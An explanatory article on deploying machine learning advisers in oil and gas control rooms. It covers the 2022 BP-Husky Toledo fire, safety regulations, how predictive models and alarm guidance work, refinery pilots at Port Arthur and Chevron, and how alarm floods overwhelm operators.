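# Deploying Machine Learning Advisers Safely in Oil and Gas Control Rooms

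## The people and equipment that keep a hazardous process under control

Oil refineries, petrochemical plants and pipelines move large quantities of flammable and toxic material through closed equipment, much of it hot and under pressure. Process safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep this material contained, to prevent the rare fire, explosion or toxic release that can kill many people at once. Ordinary workplace safety deals with injuries such as falls and crushed fingers. Computers do most of the moment-to-moment control. In a refinery they form the distributed control system (DCS), which holds temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels at chosen values and displays the state of the plant on control room screens. A board operator uses these screens to run a group of process units remotely, while outside operators walk the same units, read the local gauges and turn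 valves by hand.

Some companies now add a machine learning adviser to the operator's console. This software learns from plant data and gives the operator predictions or recommendations, but does not move valves or change settings itself. The risk-assurance company DNV reviewed the use of AI in Norway's petroleum sector for Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator. According to *AI on the fast track*, Havtil's account of that review, the sector expects to use AI for advice in the short term and for control later. Whether an adviser makes a major accident less likely depends heavily on the safeguards that already keep a small disturbance from becoming a disaster, and on who has to act.

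### Liquid in a gas drum

A refinery burns much of its own by-product gas. The gas streams meet in a fuel gas mix drum, which evens out their composition, and flow on to furnaces and boilers. Operators drain the small amount of liquid that collects in the drum. If too much builds up, it can run down the fuel line and put out a burner, leaving unburnt fuel to gather in a hot furnace, which may then explode.

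On September 20, 2022, the mix drum at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, filled with naphtha, a light and very flammable fraction of crude oil. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the evening in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). A leak that morning had shut down one unit, and the crew had bypassed another, a gas-treating plant where a tower uses naphtha to wash sulfur compounds out of gas. The crude oil tower had been unstable all day. At 5:41 p.m., a drum at the top of the crude tower was filling too fast, so a board operator opened a valve that sent the surplus naphtha to the bypassed plant. The night shift did not know that the day shift had closed the washing tower's bottom outlet. Naphtha rose in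 the washing tower until it reached a gas pipe, then flowed through the open bypass line and began to fill the mix drum at about 6:09.

Automatic control normally keeps a level from rising too high. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares it with the target, and a valve opens or closes to correct the difference. The Toledo drum had no such loop on its drain, which outside operators worked by hand. Nothing automatic stopped naphtha from entering the tower either. The design team had considered an interlock, which responds automatically to an out-of-limit reading. It would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower level was high. The project's documents described it as good design but unnecessary for protection, and CSB thinks the team may have deleted it before anyone built it.

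When automatic control cannot cope, an alarm signals to the operator that something is abnormal and needs a response within a limited time. It protects the plant only if the operator notices it, finds the cause and acts in time. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The board operator radioed the outside operators at 6:16 or 6:17, after 55 alarms in seven minutes, and they began draining the drum at once. Draining did not stop the inflow of naphtha, which was arriving at more than 18,700 barrels a day, while the closed drain line to the flare system could carry about 9,800. The refinery had no written instructions for liquid in this drum, and nothing prompted the crew to look for the source. A board operator found it and closed the naphtha valve at 7:04, after the fire had started.

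A safety instrumented system shuts a process down automatically at a dangerous limit, without relying on a person to act. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the DCS. Toledo had such systems on its furnaces, but the furnaces were downstream of the drum, so the systems could act only once liquid was already in the fuel piping. Naphtha reached the first furnace at 6:20.

Relief valves open automatically when pressure gets too high. Those on the Toledo tower were on the line leaving its top. They protected the tower from overpressure but did not keep liquid out of the bypass line. A relief valve can also cause a leak. The one that morning began when a relief valve opened elsewhere in the refinery and the piping vibrated so hard that a small drain line broke off.

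Only emergency response remained. The refinery coordinator ordered the fuel shut off at 6:27. Operations staff believed the drum held the usual water-based amine solution, which does not burn. Two outside workers, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened valves that released the liquid to the ground. A gas detector beside the drum reached the top of its alarm range at 6:39, but a configuration error had switched off its alarm in the control room. The vapor ignited at 6:46 and killed both men. Emergency teams closed the open valves and had the fire out by 10:10.

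CSB separates preventive safeguards, which keep a dangerous event from happening, from mitigative ones, which limit the harm afterwards. At Toledo, the furnace systems and relief valves could not prevent the overflow, so prevention depended on people responding to alarms. This had worked in November 2019, when naphtha flowed into the same drum by the same path and operators found the source and closed the valve before any liquid reached a furnace. The refinery added no engineered safeguard afterwards, and three years later the operators' response to alarms did not prevent the overflow.

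### The work at the console

At Toledo, a single board operator normally looked after six areas, including the crude unit, the gas-treating plant and a flare, during a 12-hour shift. The screens show diagrams of the equipment with live readings, graphs of recent trends and a list of active alarms. Much of the job is quiet work, such as adjusting a target, coordinating a change of crude oil or asking someone outside to check a gauge. One board operator described handling a high liquid level by radioing for help and watching the level drop.

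A pipeline control room looks similar but works differently. Its operator, whom US pipeline rules call a controller, uses a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from pump stations, valves and meters spread over hundreds of miles and sends commands back over telecommunications links. The readings can be seconds or minutes old, and long stretches of pipe between stations may have no instruments. While a refinery operator in trouble tends to have too many connected things happening at once, a pipeline controller more often has too little information and must infer from pressures and flows what is happening at a place nobody can see. A pipeline crew may also have a long drive to the site, whereas the outside operators at Toledo reached the drum within a minute or so of the call.

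The hardest work in either room comes in rare upsets, because the control system absorbs every disturbance it can and leaves the rest to people. Engineers call these upsets abnormal situations. They demand situation awareness, a grasp of what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next, when that grasp is hardest to keep. In January 2022 the Toledo console received about five alarms an hour. On the day of the fire it averaged more than 250 an hour, well above the threshold for an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than one person can handle. The operators had also switched most of the controllers to manual, which gave them more to do when they already had more to understand.

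Instruments also become less reliable in these conditions, because engineers calibrate them for normal operation. One of the drum's two level meters calculated the level from the weight of the liquid and was calibrated for amine solution. Naphtha is lighter, and the reading stuck at about 67 percent while the drum overflowed.

Experience does not necessarily fill the gap. The regular board operator that night had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and a colleague with six years at the board had come in to help. The crude unit had no simulator, so operators learned to manage upsets by handling real ones. One of the two told investigators that he had considered the evening a "normal upset" and thought the crew could control it.

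### Looking for hazards in advance

A process hazard analysis is a structured review in which a team works out what could go wrong in a process and which safeguards would prevent it. Toledo generally used the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team goes through the drawings section by section and combines guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse" with quantities such as flow and level. For "more level" in the mix drum, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards are in place. The US workplace rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, accepts several other methods. It requires a team with engineering and operating expertise, including someone who knows the particular process, and an update at least every five years.

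The method can find only the hazards the team thinks to ask about. The team that analysed Toledo's crude unit in 2019 considered a high level in the mix drum, but assumed that the liquid would be amine solution and judged that someone would notice in time. They did not consider naphtha. In the same year the refinery fitted an automatic valve to the bypass line, and the people who reviewed that change dismissed backflow as a concern.

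After listing the ways a process can fail, the team checks whether there are enough safeguards against each one. It counts independent protection layers, which are safeguards that can stop the accident by themselves and that neither the original fault nor the failure of another safeguard will disable. Two alarms that read the same broken sensor count as one layer at most. BP's own guidance on overfilling accepted automatic shut-off of the flow and relief valves designed for liquid that discharge to a safe place. It accepted an independent high-level alarm only if the operator would have time to respond. The Toledo refinery relied on alarms and relief valves to protect against the tower overflow and had no automatic shut-off for it.

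It is difficult to claim that people are independent safeguards. The control room crew that sent naphtha to the tower also had to respond to the drum alarm, and it relied on the same mistaken understanding of the plant for both tasks.

### What the rules demand

*Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), from the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), created the rule whose hazard analysis requirements appear above. The rule covers processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, or with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place, but exempts well drilling and normally unoccupied remote sites. Employers must write operating procedures that include steps for correcting deviations, give refresher training at least every three years, inspect and test equipment (including alarms and interlocks),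 and review changes before making them. The company chooses the safeguards for a particular tower.

The Environmental Protection Agency also addresses harm outside the site. Its risk management program, under the Clean Air Act, requires sites with listed dangerous substances to file a plan covering the possible effects of an accident, prevention measures and emergency procedures. Toledo's crude unit fell into the strictest of the program's three levels. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency added requirements in 2017, withdrew or softened some of them in 2019, restored many in 2024 and proposed in February 2026 to cut the program back again. The law firm Spencer Fane counted 14 issues in the proposal in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The proposal, still pending in August,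 would bring the program closer to OSHA's rule.

The European Union's major-hazard law is named after Seveso, the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set thresholds. Operators must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must have a written prevention policy. Operators of sites with the largest quantities must also prepare emergency plans and submit a safety report showing that they have identified and controlled their major hazards. Britain applies the same scheme through its Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, which it kept after leaving the EU. The safety regulator and the environmental agencies enforce them jointly.

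Norway's offshore rules are based on the assumption that errors will happen however good the design, so operators must have barriers in place to keep an error from becoming an accident. The barriers Havtil lists include manual overrides and independent functions that shut the process down. The rules refer to many Norwegian and international standards. A company may depart from these standards if it can show that its own approach is at least as good, but Havtil observes that most prefer to follow them and avoid the burden of proof.

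These regimes differ in who decides what is safe. A prescriptive rule spells out what a company must do, and an inspector can check it. A goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the company to demonstrate that it has been achieved. Norway and the Seveso countries lean towards goal-setting. The American rules fall in between, prescribing management tasks in some detail but seldom equipment. Prescriptive rules can miss hazards, as at Toledo, where the furnaces had protective systems in line with the industry's recommended practice, but that document gave no guidance on keeping liquid from overfilling the drum upstream. In principle, goal-setting covers such gaps, but the company's demonstration still depends on a hazard analysis by people who may not have considered naphtha, and the regulator needs enough expertise to challenge it.

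### The adviser's place among the safeguards

A machine learning adviser affects the process only if the board operator reads its message, believes it and acts on it, so the adviser belongs to the alarm-and-response layer. The safety instrumented system and the relief valves work as before, provided nobody removes any of them because of the adviser's good track record.

At Toledo, twenty-eight minutes passed between the opening of the naphtha valve and the first liquid in the mix drum, and the DCS measured the flow into the tower throughout. CSB suggests that even a simple graphic comparing flow into and out of the tower could have shown the operators where the overflow was coming from. Software that identified the source would have spared them the diagnosis, which they completed too late. But the tower's high-level alarms were also correct, and a board operator shelved them (hid them for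 a set time) as the tower filled. Operators might have set aside a correct message from the software too.

An adviser can also weaken the response if the plant's instruments give it false readings. When the outside workers opened a small valve at one of the drum's level meters, the reading fell to zero although the drum was still full. An adviser relying on that meter would have reported that the danger had passed.

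A missing warning may be harder to guard against than a wrong one. Havtil warns that a model may well raise no alarm in a situation outside its training, and any barrier that a person has to trigger then depends on someone noticing the problem from other information. An operator who has come to rely on the adviser may be checking less of that information. Havtil therefore wants ways of detecting unsafe conditions that are independent of the system containing the AI, and expects the lack of such methods to limit where the industry can use AI safely.

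## What a machine learning adviser does, from sensor readings to a message on the console

A delayed coker heats the heaviest residue of crude oil until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. The coker at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, relies on a compressor driven by a steam turbine. When steam pressure dips, the compressor can trip, or shut itself off, which stops the unit and sends gas to the flare. Operators can prevent this by cutting steam to less important equipment, but they had too little time to choose what to cut. According to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), the refinery began a pilot with the automation company Honeywell in October 2024 and first used it to predict the dips. A mistake at any step between the pressure gauge and the operator's decision can produce a wrong message or none.

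### Readings, records and labels

The adviser uses readings from the same instruments as the board operator. The readings pass through the distributed control system (DCS) into a historian, a database that stores years of time-stamped values for each signal under a name called a tag. Engineers train the model on past values and then run it on live ones.

Instruments can fail in ways that are hard to notice. A transmitter, the device that sends a measurement to the control room, may freeze at its last value or drift slowly away from the true one. An ordinary alarm sounds only when a reading crosses a limit, so it stays silent if a reading freezes inside the limits. Honeywell has built a separate software agent to look for such readings, as one of its managers, Colin Hams, explained in Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). A model using the stuck level reading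 at Toledo would have treated the drum as two-thirds full and its level as steady.

Before training, engineers clean the records by cutting out shutdowns, instrument tests and impossible values. They can easily cut too much, because readings from a violent upset can look like those from a broken instrument, and the upsets are the most important hours to train on. Many data historians also save space by storing a new value only when it differs enough from the last one stored, which can erase the small movements that come before a large one.

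Serious upsets are rare, so the model has few to learn from. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on ethylene oxidation, describes real failure data as hard to obtain and often sparse. The researchers simulated failures and learned rules from those. But a simulated failure contains only the physics that the programmers put in. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) criticizes the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use to compare methods, for producing data much better behaved than a real plant's. Chemical companies have plenty of real data, but academics cannot get it, and most methods that do well on simulated data remain unproven on industrial data. A refinery can therefore learn little from a benchmark score about how a method would do on its own coker.

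A model that predicts a particular event also needs labels, which are the correct answers attached to stretches of the record. For steam dips, a computer can add the labels by marking, for example, the 15 minutes before each time the pressure fell below a limit. Even these labels can mislead the model if an operator spotted trouble and cut steam demand in time. The record then shows warning signs with no dip after them, so the model learns to treat those signs as harmless.

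Labels for the right response to an alarm are harder to produce, because somebody has to judge what that response was. An easier option is to use whatever the operators did. At the start of a joint project with Chevron, Honeywell (2024) described software that would search past records for operator actions that returned the process to normal. Those records reflect operators' habits as well as their skill. Software trained on Toledo's records would probably have recommended draining the drum on the night of the fire, because that was the usual response to a high level, but the remedy was to close a valve elsewhere. A crew had closed the valve in 2019, but that would have been one example among many in those records.

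### Features, scores and thresholds

Engineers seldom feed a model raw readings alone. They also calculate features, quantities that bring out what matters in the readings. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at Port Arthur, said that the first steam model was reasonably accurate but gave limited lead time, and that four added features improved it. For a pressure p, a lower limit L and a time step τ, the usual definitions are:

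- distance to the limit: p(t) − L
- rate of change: [p(t) − p(t − τ)] / τ
- acceleration: [p(t) − 2p(t − τ) + p(t − 2τ)] / τ²
- volatility: the standard deviation of p over a recent window

In an invented example, the steam pressure is 600 psi, the lower limit is 540 psi, and the pressure is falling by 4 psi a minute. At a constant rate, it reaches the limit in 15 minutes. If the fall is also speeding up by half a psi per minute every minute, it reaches the limit in about nine and a half minutes. A display of only the current pressure would show 600 psi in both cases.

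These features also magnify noise. If each reading has an independent random error of size σ, the error in the rate is √2·σ/τ and the error in the acceleration is √6·σ/τ². With a reading error of 1 psi and a step of one minute, the error in the acceleration is about 2.4, nearly five times the half psi in the example. A five-minute step reduces it to about 0.1 but makes the model slower to detect a change.

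The model turns the features into a score, often an estimate of the probability that the event will happen within a set time. Simple arithmetic could produce the forecast above, so a model is worth using if other signals improve the forecast. It can use only the signals it receives. In Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), the company's engineer Frederic Robert said that adding external factors such as weather could improve the steam predictions.

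The score becomes a message only when it passes a threshold. Precision is the share of the model's warnings that are correct, recall is the share of real events that the model warns of, and lead time is the time between a correct warning and the event. If a unit has 20 steam dips in a year and the model issues 40 warnings, 16 of them correct and each for a different dip, precision is 40 percent (16 of 40) and recall is 80 percent (16 of 20). With a higher threshold, the model might issue 15 warnings, 12 of them correct, for a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 60 percent. A higher threshold also usually shortens lead time, because the score rises as the dip approaches and takes longer to reach the threshold. How low a site can set the threshold depends on how many false alerts its operators can tolerate.

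Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, can make a useless model look excellent. A model that makes a yes-or-no prediction every ten minutes makes 52,560 a year. If 20 dips occur in that year and the model warns of none, it makes about 20 wrong predictions and is 99.96 percent accurate.

### The message and the operator's response

Honeywell's brochure *Experion Operations Assistant* describes two displays that the software in use at Port Arthur shows on the board operator's ordinary console. The "lookahead runway" shows scheduled and predicted events together, grouped by process area and equipment. The other display opens when there is an alarm and gathers the relevant readings, including those upstream and downstream. An expert or senior operator must approve each piece of analysis and each recommended action before operators can see it.

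Approval keeps bad advice off the console, but the approver cannot know whether conditions on a given night will match those the advice assumes. The operator has to judge that, perhaps with many other alarms on the screen.

Lead time has to cover noticing the message, understanding it, deciding, acting and waiting for the process to respond. The time the Toledo crew took to radio for help would leave only five or six minutes of a 12-minute warning for everything else.

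The harm from acting on a wrong warning also varies. If operators shed steam load for a dip that never comes, some equipment runs short of steam for a while, but if they cut the feed to a unit on a false warning, they may start an upset. The same precision can therefore be good enough for one recommendation and much too low for another.

### Kinds of adviser

A model that predicts a specific event, such as a steam dip, gives the operator a message with a clear meaning, and engineers can check afterwards whether the event happened. The model needs enough past examples of that event, and it predicts only that event, so a model for steam dips does not warn of a failing pump.

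Engineers train software that detects unusual behaviour on normal operation, and it flags departures without needing a list of faults. One common method is principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations in which the readings normally vary together. For example, fuel flow and furnace temperature usually rise together. If the fuel rises and the temperature does not, the pair breaks the pattern, even though each reading is within its own limits. A vendor's contribution to the *Q4 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, recommends this method because it can reveal changed relationships without labelled data. However, unusual readings are not necessarily dangerous. A new crude oil, a cold night and a routine start-up can all depart from the pattern, while a fault that was there throughout the training period counts as normal. The operator also has to work out the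 cause of each message.

ControlRooms, a Texas company, sells this kind of detection with an assistant that suggests remedies, records operators' notes and drafts shift handovers. In Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company claims its software detects anomalies before conventional alarms sound and filters out false positives. It says more than 30 plants use the software, but gives no rate of false or missed alerts.

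Alarm guidance begins after an alarm has sounded, so it gives no lead time. It looks up similar past events and shows the operator the likely cause and a recommended response. This speeds up diagnosis, especially for someone who has never seen that alarm. Some researchers would rather model how operators behave. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) considers whether records of how people acknowledge and respond to alarms could predict a correct response, and finds such records difficult to obtain from plants.

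Language-model assistants answer questions in ordinary words, search procedures and drawings, or run a diagnosis. They can respond to questions nobody prepared for, but can also invent answers. Hams said that Honeywell avoids generating advice during an upset. Instead, a small language model turns written procedures into work instructions beforehand, and the plant's own experts verify the instructions for every situation before operators receive them. These instructions may not fit a new kind of upset, when an operator most needs help.

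Diagnosis is difficult even on a small scale. *OperAItor* (2026) puts language-model agents in charge of a simulated plant with 22 alarms, where a single equipment fault can set off several. The ordinary controllers may already have reached their limits trying to compensate. An agent that treats each alarm as a separate problem will respond to symptoms instead of the fault that causes them, and acknowledging an alarm has no effect on the plant itself.

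### The Port Arthur pilot

The steam model's trial at Port Arthur ran for a year from May 2025. That November, Honeywell (2025) announced that the software had forecast five "potential events" an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. Robert described the five as pressure dips and said the target was 10 to 15 minutes of warning. According to Automation World's *Use of Predictive AI in the Oil & Gas Industry Offers Lessons*, the warnings let operators shed lower-priority loads and prevent compressor shutdowns.

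Klein gave newer figures at a Honeywell user conference in June 2026. He said the model now predicted dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, with an average gain of about 18 minutes, and that accuracy had "increased by 85%". The average could be 18 only if nearly every warning was at the top of the range. If accuracy rose by 85 percent of its old value, the first model was right at most 54 percent of the time, which does not fit well with his description of it as reasonably accurate. He may have meant that accuracy rose to 85 percent. Klein also measured the gain over earlier practice, while Honeywell counted its 12 minutes back from an alarm. When Honeywell (2026) put the product on sale in March, it gave an average of 5 to 10 minutes across pilots that included Chevron's, without separating the sites.

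None of these accounts defines accuracy or gives precision or recall. We can't calculate recall from five correct forecasts without knowing how many dips the model missed. Even if it missed none, five is a small sample, because a model that catches only 55 percent of dips has a one-in-twenty chance of catching five in a row. We can't calculate precision either, because nobody has published the number of false alarms.

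By June 2026 operators had acted on at least two alerts. Klein took this as validation that the tool was usable in real time, which is fair, since an adviser is only useful if operators act on it. But this does not show that the alerts prevented two trips. If an operator sheds load and the pressure holds, the record looks the same whether the action averted a dip or the warning was false. A site could compare the number of trips with and without the adviser over similar periods. It could also run the model on live data without showing operators the output, then check whether the predicted dips occur. TotalEnergies and Honeywell have reported neither comparison. Without one, a season with few power fluctuations could make the adviser look effective.

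The other two prediction models began in July 2025. A coke drum fills with hot oil, and crews clear out the solid coke before filling it again, in a cycle of about 24 hours. The software updated its estimates hourly and warned when the drums' cycles fell out of sync. Klein reported that the drum-level model was 75 percent accurate, but the refinery did not keep it, because when to switch drums also depends on conditions the model did not include. Robert had already suggested adding severe weather, maintenance work and equipment failures in connected units.

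Coke also builds up inside the tubes of the coker's heater. Operators blast it off with steam, which is called spalling, and have to plan this so that they lose little production. In November 2025 the spalling prediction had been correct for the one event the site had tested it on. By June the reported accuracy was about 75 percent, with a new prediction every two hours over a cycle of 28 to 30 days. That makes around 350 predictions per cycle, and the 75 percent may refer to those or to the spalling events. Predictions made two hours apart are nearly the same, so 350 of them are a much weaker test than 350 independent predictions would be.

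The refinery dropped its drum-switch model at 75 percent but saw strong potential in its spalling model at about 75 percent. Supervisors have days to plan for spalling, and a rough date helps them have the right people on hand. A drum switch happens within hours, and the operators already know things that the model does not. A site deciding whether to keep a model has to consider the decision it would change as well as its percentage.

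The fourth trial, of alarm guidance, started in January 2026 and covered more than 300 tags on the coker. The software drew on past alarms and responses and on the plant's piping and instrument diagrams, and site experts checked and approved the guidance. Klein considered it most valuable for new operators and those still working their way up to the board. The refinery extended the evaluation and has published no comparison of response times or errors with and without the guidance. Klein said that the technology was not "plug-and-play" and needed support, and advised other sites to involve operators from the beginning.

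### Chevron's alarm guidance

Chevron and Honeywell built their guidance from five to ten years of alarms, operator actions and outcomes. In Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge*, the Chevron engineer Amit Jain explained that when an operator changes a setting after an alarm, the change may be a response to that alarm or to something elsewhere in the plant. Machine learning alone could not tell the difference and gave, in Jain's words, "a lot of hallucinations".

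The team added a knowledge graph, which maps how equipment, controls and safety procedures connect, including which alarms can lead to which shutdowns. The software uses it to discount actions on equipment that has no link to the alarm. When two connected things go wrong together, though, the record is still ambiguous about which one prompted an action. People then review each recommended response, much as they do when first deciding what an alarm is for, and the approved version appears on the operator's console.

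Jain gave no performance figures in 2025. A year later Hams credited the system with faster responses and more accurate and consistent handling at Chevron, also without figures. Such claims need care because, if the engineers count a response as correct when it matches the recommended one, operators who follow the guidance will score well by definition, even where the guidance copies an old habit that was wrong.

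### Where advice ends

A program can produce the same numbers whether it advises operators or controls equipment directly. The chemical company ENEOS Materials moved from an adviser to a controller at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Weather and the supply of waste heat kept disturbing the column, and neither the distributed control system (DCS) nor more advanced control software had managed to set two of its valves well, so operators set them by hand. The automation supplier Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward.

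Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how a program went from advising operators to controlling valves. The program first learned on a simulator. It then worked as an adviser, with operators reviewing its choices and typing its valve settings into the DCS themselves. In January 2022 it began to set the valves directly, and it ran for 35 days. During that run, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. They could return to normal DCS control at any time, and the plant's safety instrumentation stayed in place. The program resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in 2023.

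Yokogawa (2023) reports 40 percent less steam use than under manual control. This is the company's own figure for routine control of a column, so it is not evidence of how the program would handle a rare upset. Yokogawa's accounts also conflict on whether the model changed after a plant shutdown, which matters for safety. In the 2023 announcement, the company called the program robust because the same model could stay in use after changes made to the plant during the shutdown. In a later account, it said a new, more stable version started up after that shutdown.

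Honeywell's newer product, Experion Cognition, is for abnormal situations. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) announced a proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, in which AI models "proactively act on behalf of the operator" to help resolve anomalies. Software that does this no longer fits the definition of an adviser. But another Honeywell manager, Graeme Laycock, said in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* that the product makes changes the user has approved, and that users can pause it and review its proposed actions. An operator who must approve every action has to look at each proposal, whereas one who can only intervene has to notice that something needs stopping while the software keeps running.

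Hams gave the example of software replacing a drifting sensor's value with a calculated one by itself. The ordinary controllers then use the new value to control the process. At Toledo, a replacement calculated on the assumption that the drum held amine solution would have been wrong too.

In *Borouge advances industry-first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais facility*, a statement on Zawya, Borouge says that the test took place in live production and showed potential for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs. Borouge gives no method or comparison for these figures, and it announces further demonstration as the next step. Borouge (2025) had also begun a separate proof of concept with Yokogawa. Honeywell expects the product to broaden each operator's responsibilities. If a company uses it to give one person more units, that person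 has more to take over when the software stops, and may have less recent practice with any of them.

Researchers are testing ways to keep a language model from causing damage once it can act. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) let the model propose a recovery step, which a separate validator checks against fixed rules or a simulation before any equipment moves. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) gives a model a limited set of actions above the ordinary control loops of a simulated plant and tests each proposal in simulation first. It also examines whether the model's reasoning improves control at all, or whether the stability comes from the limits and the screening. If it comes mostly from the screening, a plant could replace the model with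 a simpler planner and lose little. But as with any hazard analysis, a simulation can reject an action only for dangers that its builders included.

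## Alarm floods and the use of machine learning to reduce them

An adviser's message appears on the same console as alarms, and in a serious upset the operator has to notice it among hundreds of them. Researchers and vendors are therefore applying machine learning to the alarms, to reduce their number or identify which ones share a cause.

### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

The units of a refinery feed one another, so a fault in one usually spreads to others. Toledo's crude tower relied on three pumparounds for cooling. These are streams that pumps draw from the side of the tower, cool and send back. According to CSB, the tower lost the bottom pumparound at 5:41 on the evening of the 2022 fire, the middle one at 5:47 and the top one at 6:12. Each loss disturbed temperatures, pressures and flows in the tower and in the equipment downstream, many of which have their own alarms.

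Setting alarm limits too close together increases the number of alarms. The drum at the top of that tower had a high-level alarm at 68 percent and a "high-high" alarm at 70 percent. A high-high alarm should mean that the response to the first alarm has not worked. With only two percentage points between the limits, both alarms sounded at 5:39, and the operators received the same information twice.

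A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm again and again, which engineers call chatter. The usual fix is a deadband. In the simulated plant of *OperAItor*, a high alarm with limit L and deadband h turns on when the reading reaches L and clears only when the reading falls below L − h. If a tank's limit is 80 percent and its level moves back and forth between 79 and 81, an alarm without a deadband sounds every time the level rises to 80. With a deadband of three points, it sounds once and stays on until the level drops below 77. Engineers can also add an on-delay, so that the alarm sounds only if the reading stays past the limit for a few seconds. Unlike a deadband, an on-delay reduces the warning time by the length of the delay.

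Other alarms are accurate but useless. When operators shut down a pump on purpose, its low-flow and low-pressure alarms still sound because their limits are set for a running pump. State-based alarming instead changes the limits or switches alarms off, depending on whether the equipment is running, starting up or shut down. Toledo used it for some equipment.

There are also more alarms than there used to be. Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators’ Response* that an engineer can add one to a modern DCS with a few clicks. Their data come from an ammonia plant where a total power outage forced an emergency shutdown, and the rate then often passed 1,000 alarms a day. That averages just under seven every ten minutes, which is not a flood, but alarms bunch together, so the rate in the worst ten minutes is higher than the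 daily average.

### Milford Haven and the standards that followed

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Tamascelli and colleagues, citing the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, list poor prioritization and an excessive alarm rate among the contributing causes. The investigators published their report in 1997, and two years later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) issued its guide, EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Milford Haven was one of several influences. ISA also credits earlier work, such as a 2003 recommendation from NAMUR, an association of process control users in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries.

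In 2014, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted ISA-18.2 into an international standard, IEC 62682, which ISA then used as the starting point for its own 2016 edition. A second edition of IEC 62682 followed (IEC, 2022). ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) remains current in the United States, although ISA has begun work on a third edition. EEMUA 191 reached its fourth edition in late 2024. According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), this edition matches its terms to the latest standards and adds material on remote sites, which is relevant to pipelines.

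ISA-18.2 arranges alarm management as a life cycle. A site first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm, how to assign priorities and who may change a limit. In the next stage, rationalization, a team reviews each alarm and records its likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the operator's response and the time available. A signal that requires no response from the operator should not be an alarm. Engineers then design and install the remaining alarms, and the site operates, maintains, monitors and audits them. If monitoring shows that an alarm performs poorly, the team reviews it again.

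The same test applies to an adviser's messages. A forecast that steam pressure will fall in 12 minutes could qualify as an alarm if the operator can shed load. A message that a furnace is behaving unusually probably could not, and belongs on a separate list of alerts. A working group of the ISA-18.2 committee has been writing a report on alerts, prompts and other notifications. ISA has also set up a digital methods working group, whose scope may include AI.

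An alarm flood usually means more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system be in flood less than about 1 percent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. For the period just after a major upset, EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes as "hard to cope with" and predicts that operators will stop using the system at more than 100. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, advises a site to study its alarms whenever the peak exceeds 50 in 10 minutes.

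### What a monthly average hides

On the day of the fire that killed two men, the Toledo console recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. From the start of the night shift, at about 4:50 p.m., until the vapor ignited at 6:46, it received between 24 and 281 alarms every 10 minutes. Between the mix drum's high-level alarm and the radio call, an alarm came every eight or nine seconds. The drum's alarm was color-coded as high priority, but color does little to make an alarm stand out when new ones keep arriving. One board operator told CSB that he remembered "feeling very overwhelmed".

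By the standard measure, the same console had often looked healthy that year:

| Period in 2022 | Average alarms per hour | Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| February | 5.65 | 0.30% |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% |
| July (start-up) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| August (start-up) | 15.39 | 3.94% |
| September 19 | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| September 20 (the fire) | 254.50 | 68.75% |

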